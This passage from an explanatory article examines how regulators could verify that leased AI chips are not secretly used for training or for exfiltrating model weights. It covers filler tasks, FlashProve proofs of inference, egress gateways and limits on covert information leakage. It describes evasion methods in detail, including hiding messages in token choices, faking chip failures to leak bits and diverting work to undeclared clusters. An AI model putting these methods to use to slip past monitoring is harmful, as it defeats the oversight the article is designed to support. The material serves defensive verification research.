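The size of the gap is uncertain because it depends on the utilisation the chips could reach in training. At 50 per cent, the capacity would be 1.25 × 10^26 and the gap 8.8 × 10^25. Baker and colleagues say that verifiers still need good ways to estimate the best utilisation for a given workload. A dishonest tenant would want verifiers to underestimate it. The tenant might also declare that its chatbot ran on slow software, to make the conversations seem to need more chip-hours than they did.

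Repeated work creates another difficulty. Many chatbots begin every conversation with the same long instructions, and it is ordinary good practice for the server to process these once and reuse the result. But if half the tokens in the record come from reused results, a verifier that counts the full computation for each conversation will conclude that the tenant's chips did twice as much work as they actually did. Baker and colleagues therefore discuss how to account for duplicated operations.

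### Filling the spare capacity

One way to deal with idle chips is to keep them busy with tasks that the verifier can check. The tasks must be unpredictable, so that the operator cannot compute the answers in advance, and much easier to check than to perform.

Large matrix multiplications, which Monfared and colleagues used in one of their timing puzzles, are a good candidate. The verifier sends two large matrices of random whole numbers, A and B, and the chip returns their product, C. The verifier then picks a random column of numbers, r, and compares A(Br) with Cr. The two always agree if C is right and almost certainly differ if it is wrong. For matrices with 16,384 rows and columns, the multiplication takes 8.8 × 10^12 operations, or about 22 milliseconds on an H100. The check takes about 5,500 times fewer operations. The products would be too large to send over the network every 22 milliseconds,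 but the operator could send a hash of each one and produce a few in full when the verifier asked.

Filling 63 per cent of the example cluster's practical capacity for 90 days would use at most about 61,000 megawatt-hours of electricity. At $70 per megawatt-hour, that would cost $4.3 million, only 2 per cent of the rent. But the electricity would be wasted on multiplying random numbers. "Proof of useful work" would replace this with calculations that somebody wants, such as scientific simulations.

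This is hard because the verifier has to know the least computation a task requires. In Bitcoin mining, nobody has found a method much better than trying one hash after another. Useful calculations often have shortcuts, and even matrix multiplication has one. A method known since 1969 divides each matrix into four blocks and multiplies them with seven block multiplications instead of eight. If the verifier had not allowed for this method, an operator could use it to free up to an eighth of the time meant for the filler tasks. On the example lease, that is about 8 × 10^24 operations, not far below the EU's threshold. The method's extra additions and memory use would reduce the saving in practice.

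The filler tasks also have to free the chips for real users within a fraction of a second, so the verifier would need to know when the chatbot was really busy. An operator with a second, undeclared cluster could send the filler tasks there and keep its declared chips free.

If only the tenant is under suspicion, a simpler solution is for the tenant to return the chips it does not need at night so that the provider can rent them to somebody else. The tenant saves money and can't train on those chips while they are returned. This does not guard against a dishonest provider, which would then have the idle chips itself.

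### FlashProve and cryptographic proofs

To repeat a conversation, the verifier normally needs the model's weights, which are among an AI company's most valuable secrets. A cryptographic proof lets the verifier confirm the result without them. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype for proving inference, built with researchers from EPFL and MIT and the company StarkWare, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

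The provider first publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights. After answering a request, it generates a short proof, called a zkSNARK, that the model with this fingerprint produces this reply. Anyone with the fingerprint, the request and the reply can check the proof, which does not reveal the weights.

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token. One H100 could generate proofs for about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens was about 19 megabytes, and checking it took 17 seconds on an ordinary processor with 24 threads. The provider needs about 39 minutes to prepare the fingerprint, which lasts for about 16 million requests.

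According to Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, generating the proofs took roughly 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as ordinary software needs to read the same text. The multiple would probably be lower for all of a chatbot's computation, because writing answers uses a GPU less efficiently than reading prompts. Even so, proving all of the example cluster's work could take more than a million additional accelerators. Proving a sample would be easy. If proving time rises in proportion to the number of active parameters, proofs for 300 requests to the one-trillion-parameter model would take about 46 GPU-hours.

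The technology has improved quickly. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model. FlashProve would take about nine seconds. *Sable* (2026), which describes a competing system, finds that FlashProve is 6 to 11 times faster per token and active parameter than *Sable*'s own proofs of a similarly structured model. *AViD Workshop 2026* says real-time proofs for frontier models are increasingly plausible in the coming years, and mentions research on extending such proofs to the amount of computation used in training.

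FlashProve is still far from handling a commercial chatbot. According to Infobae, its main restrictions are that it handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, works only with "mixture of experts" models (which use part of the network for each token), and proves a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and answers without randomness. Ordinary servers use floating-point arithmetic. Ticong reports that researchers compared 192 replies from such a server with the whole-number model's preferred tokens, and none matched at every position. An honest provider would have to change how it serves its model, or the verifier would have to accept a looser match.

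Anthropic's researchers proved the protocol's security in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. But according to Help Net Security, Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all describe exactly the same system.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, presents software that tries to prove a model's replies were computed correctly in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. The software checks random blocks of the calculation and allows for rounding errors in each. With its default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation in each category and still pass. Song chose this limit to catch providers that secretly substitute a cheaper model, which usually affects most of the calculation. The limit is too loose for compute accounting, because if the tenant in the example skipped half of its declared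 3.7 × 10^25 operations, it would free enough compute for a training run almost twice the EU's threshold.

A limit of 10 per cent would require 2,073 samples for each reply instead of 315, and about 6.6 times as much work to generate the proof. Both sample counts are higher than the 300 checks for a transcript because the software, not an inspector, chooses the samples. It derives them from the record, so a dishonest provider could keep changing the record until it got a favourable selection. In Song's tests, one proof for a very small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, took seven and a half minutes on a GPU.

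Neither system can show that the chips did nothing else. Song writes that the proof is about possession of a valid calculation, "not about which GPU executed what". The tenant could answer its users on a few of the leased chips, or on machines elsewhere, and generate valid proofs while the rest of the cluster trained a model. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026), Anthropic says only that such proofs could contribute to a toolkit for verifying limits on the pace of AI development.

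### Recording everything that leaves

Cankaya and colleagues accept that hidden work may take place and try to stop its results from getting out. Their design puts a gateway on every cable between a data centre's accelerators and the outside world:

1. The gateway removes places where an operator could hide a message. It overwrites the free fields in each packet's header and releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries no signal.
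2. It calculates hashes of the packets' contents and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The operator stores the contents.
3. The verifier later picks some of the hashes at random. The operator has to produce the matching data inside a secure facility and show that the declared model gives those outputs for those inputs.

The operator and the verifier do not have to trust a common processor. Optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre without electronics, give each side its own copy of the signals, so both can check what the gateway did. Both sides also contribute to the random numbers that the gateway writes into the headers, so neither can choose them alone.

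Storage would not be a serious obstacle. Some chatbots send each token in a separate message with about 200 bytes of formatting around it. If the example cluster generated a million tokens a second, these messages would total 1.6 petabytes over 90 days, far less than the checkpoints for a training run of the same length.

The weak point is the wording of the chatbot's answers. If the verifier tolerates small differences when it repeats a conversation, the operator can use them to encode a message. Cankaya and colleagues presented their design at ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference, where a related proposal, *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, made this leak the quantity to limit. The verifier measures how well a permitted calculation predicts each token that leaves. If the calculation gives a token the probability p, the token contains

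log₂(1 ÷ p)

bits of information that the calculation cannot explain. If it predicts the token with certainty, there are none. At a probability of 93 per cent there are about 0.1, and if it cannot predict the token at all, there are about 17 for a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens.

Cankaya and colleagues use 0.1 bits per token, which they derive from earlier experiments that repeated answers with known random seeds. At a million tokens a second, that is 100,000 bits per second, or about 1.1 gigabytes a day. At that rate, removing the 2 terabytes of weights in a one-trillion-parameter model would take about five years, much longer than the lease.

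The result depends heavily on how much text the cluster produces and how far the cheater compresses the model. The table assumes that the cheater can use every token and that a 4-bit copy of the weights is worth stealing.

| Tokens written per second | Leak per day | Time for 2 terabytes | Time for a 4-bit copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.1 gigabytes | 5 years | 15 months |
| 6.4 million | 6.9 gigabytes | 9.5 months | 72 days |
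| 64 million | 69 gigabytes | 29 days | 7 days |

The middle row is about the highest token rate the 32,000 chips could reach while serving a model with one trillion active parameters. The last row uses the 2,000 tokens per second per chip that Cankaya and colleagues assume, which would require a declared model about a tenth that size. In their example, 200,000 such chips could leak a 1-terabyte model in less than three days. The verifier should therefore set the limit in gigabytes for the whole lease, based on the amount of traffic. It could also require exactly repeatable answers, which would push the leak per token towards zero.

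Other leaks are much smaller. An operator could pretend that a chip had failed partway through an answer and use the stopping point to encode about 13 bits. At normal failure rates, the example cluster would have about 15 failures a day, enough to leak about 200 bits daily, or 25 characters of text.

The gateway is so far only a design and a software simulation, which handled about 39 megabits per second, a small fraction of the speed of a single data centre cable. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* only sketches a prototype. Both designs also assume that data has no other way out, so someone has to make sure that nobody adds a cable or carries a disk out of the building.

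### Models that stay inside

An operator could benefit from a hidden model without removing it from the data centre, by training and running it on the same chips and sending out only its conclusions. A leak of 1.1 gigabytes a day is small compared with a frontier model, but it equals about 1,800 books of 100,000 words. If the model designed drugs, searched for software flaws or did AI research, its results could easily fit through a channel of that size, and some would fit into the 25 characters a day that could be sent by faking failures.

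The bound is more useful against a tenant than against an operator. A tenant loses the machines after 90 days, and the provider can erase the disks, so any model still on them is lost. At a million tokens a second, the tenant could have sent out about 97 gigabytes by then. That is a twentieth of the large model, but enough for the weights of a 48-billion-parameter model in 16-bit format. An operator has no such deadline and can keep using its hidden model for years.

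Cankaya and colleagues recognise that an operator could combine hidden work with very short messages, and say that preventing this requires other checks on how the chips are used. One such check is to put more taps on the cables between servers. A conventional training run across the example cluster's 4,000 servers has to exchange updates over those cables. If the taps could detect any such exchange, any run that escaped them would have to fit on a single eight-chip server. In 90 days, that server could do about 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP, or 1/4,000 of the run the verifier wants to rule out.

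Cankaya and colleagues describe the internal taps as forthcoming work, and Baker and colleagues include both the taps and the analysis among the unsolved problems. The verifier would have to show that all traffic between the servers belonged to the declared chatbot, and a large model's internal traffic is much greater and more complicated than the text it exchanges with users.

### Assurance and secrecy

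Arms control agreements often fail because inspections thorough enough to give assurance would also reveal more than a state will let a rival see, such as how a weapon works or where it is. The same problem arises with AI data centres. To check the example lease thoroughly, a verifier might want access to the model's weights, the software, the users' conversations and the traffic between chips. A rival government could use the weights directly and learn from the software how to run its own models more cheaply. If the operator withholds all of this, the verifier may have little evidence beyond the data centre's electricity use.

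Shavit replies with the precedent of the START treaties on nuclear weapons, under which Russia let American inspectors examine its missiles at random because it gained assurance that the United States was respecting the same limits. The precedent shows that rivals will accept intrusive checks if they benefit equally. But inspecting AI models can carry a risk of theft that counting missiles does not, because anyone who obtains a model's weights has the model.

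Technical proposals therefore try to let the verifier learn the result of a check and nothing else. In Shavit's system and the gateway design, it receives hashes, which do not reveal the underlying data. Only a small random sample goes on to further checks. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes three ways to recompute that sample:

- **The operator recomputes it inside an enclosure that the verifier controls.** The operator has to be sure that its secrets cannot leave the enclosure.
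- **The verifier recomputes it inside an enclosure that the operator controls.** The operator can guard its secrets more easily, but the verifier has to be sure that nobody interferes with the calculation.
- **The operator supplies a zero-knowledge proof.** Neither side needs an enclosure, but the proof takes far more computing than the original work.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* treats recomputation in a facility with no outside connection as the main plan and zero-knowledge proofs as a possible replacement if they mature. This seems sensible for now, because rerunning a few hundred conversations takes little compute and today's proofs do not cover how commercial chatbots run. However, Scher and Thiergart call a data centre that both sides trust "a tall order". Each government would have to believe the other had not hidden a transmitter in the building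 or a flaw in the chips.

These methods reduce the exposure but do not remove it. The number and timing of hashes reveal how busy a data centre is. The operator must also keep its users' conversations for as long as the verifier may ask about them, which creates a large store of private data that hackers could target. FlashProve hides a model's weights but not its architecture, and Anthropic warns that the time taken to generate a proof might reveal something about the weights.

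The conflict is milder inside one country, because a national regulator does not compete with the companies it inspects and courts can punish officials who leak trade secrets. Baker and colleagues would also limit verification to very large projects, which would leave most companies and researchers alone. They want several parties to approve any enforcement action, so that no government could use the verification system to seize control of another's computers.

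Baker and colleagues' full proposal has six layers of verification, designed to work largely independently. Three are technical: security features in the chips, taps on the network, and external sensors combined with re-execution. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. A cheater would have to defeat all six, and a flaw in one kind of hardware would not compromise the whole system. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until there has been substantial research and testing. The trusted clusters, network taps and tamper-proof enclosures still need development.

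Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology and do not require anyone to hand over a model. Their success depends on how many people know about the hidden run and how loyal they are. A tenant that trains a model on 32,000 chips while claiming to run a chatbot needs engineers to prepare the data and keep the run going. A reward for reporting the run might persuade one of them to come forward, but engineers working for a government that punishes informers would have much more to lose.
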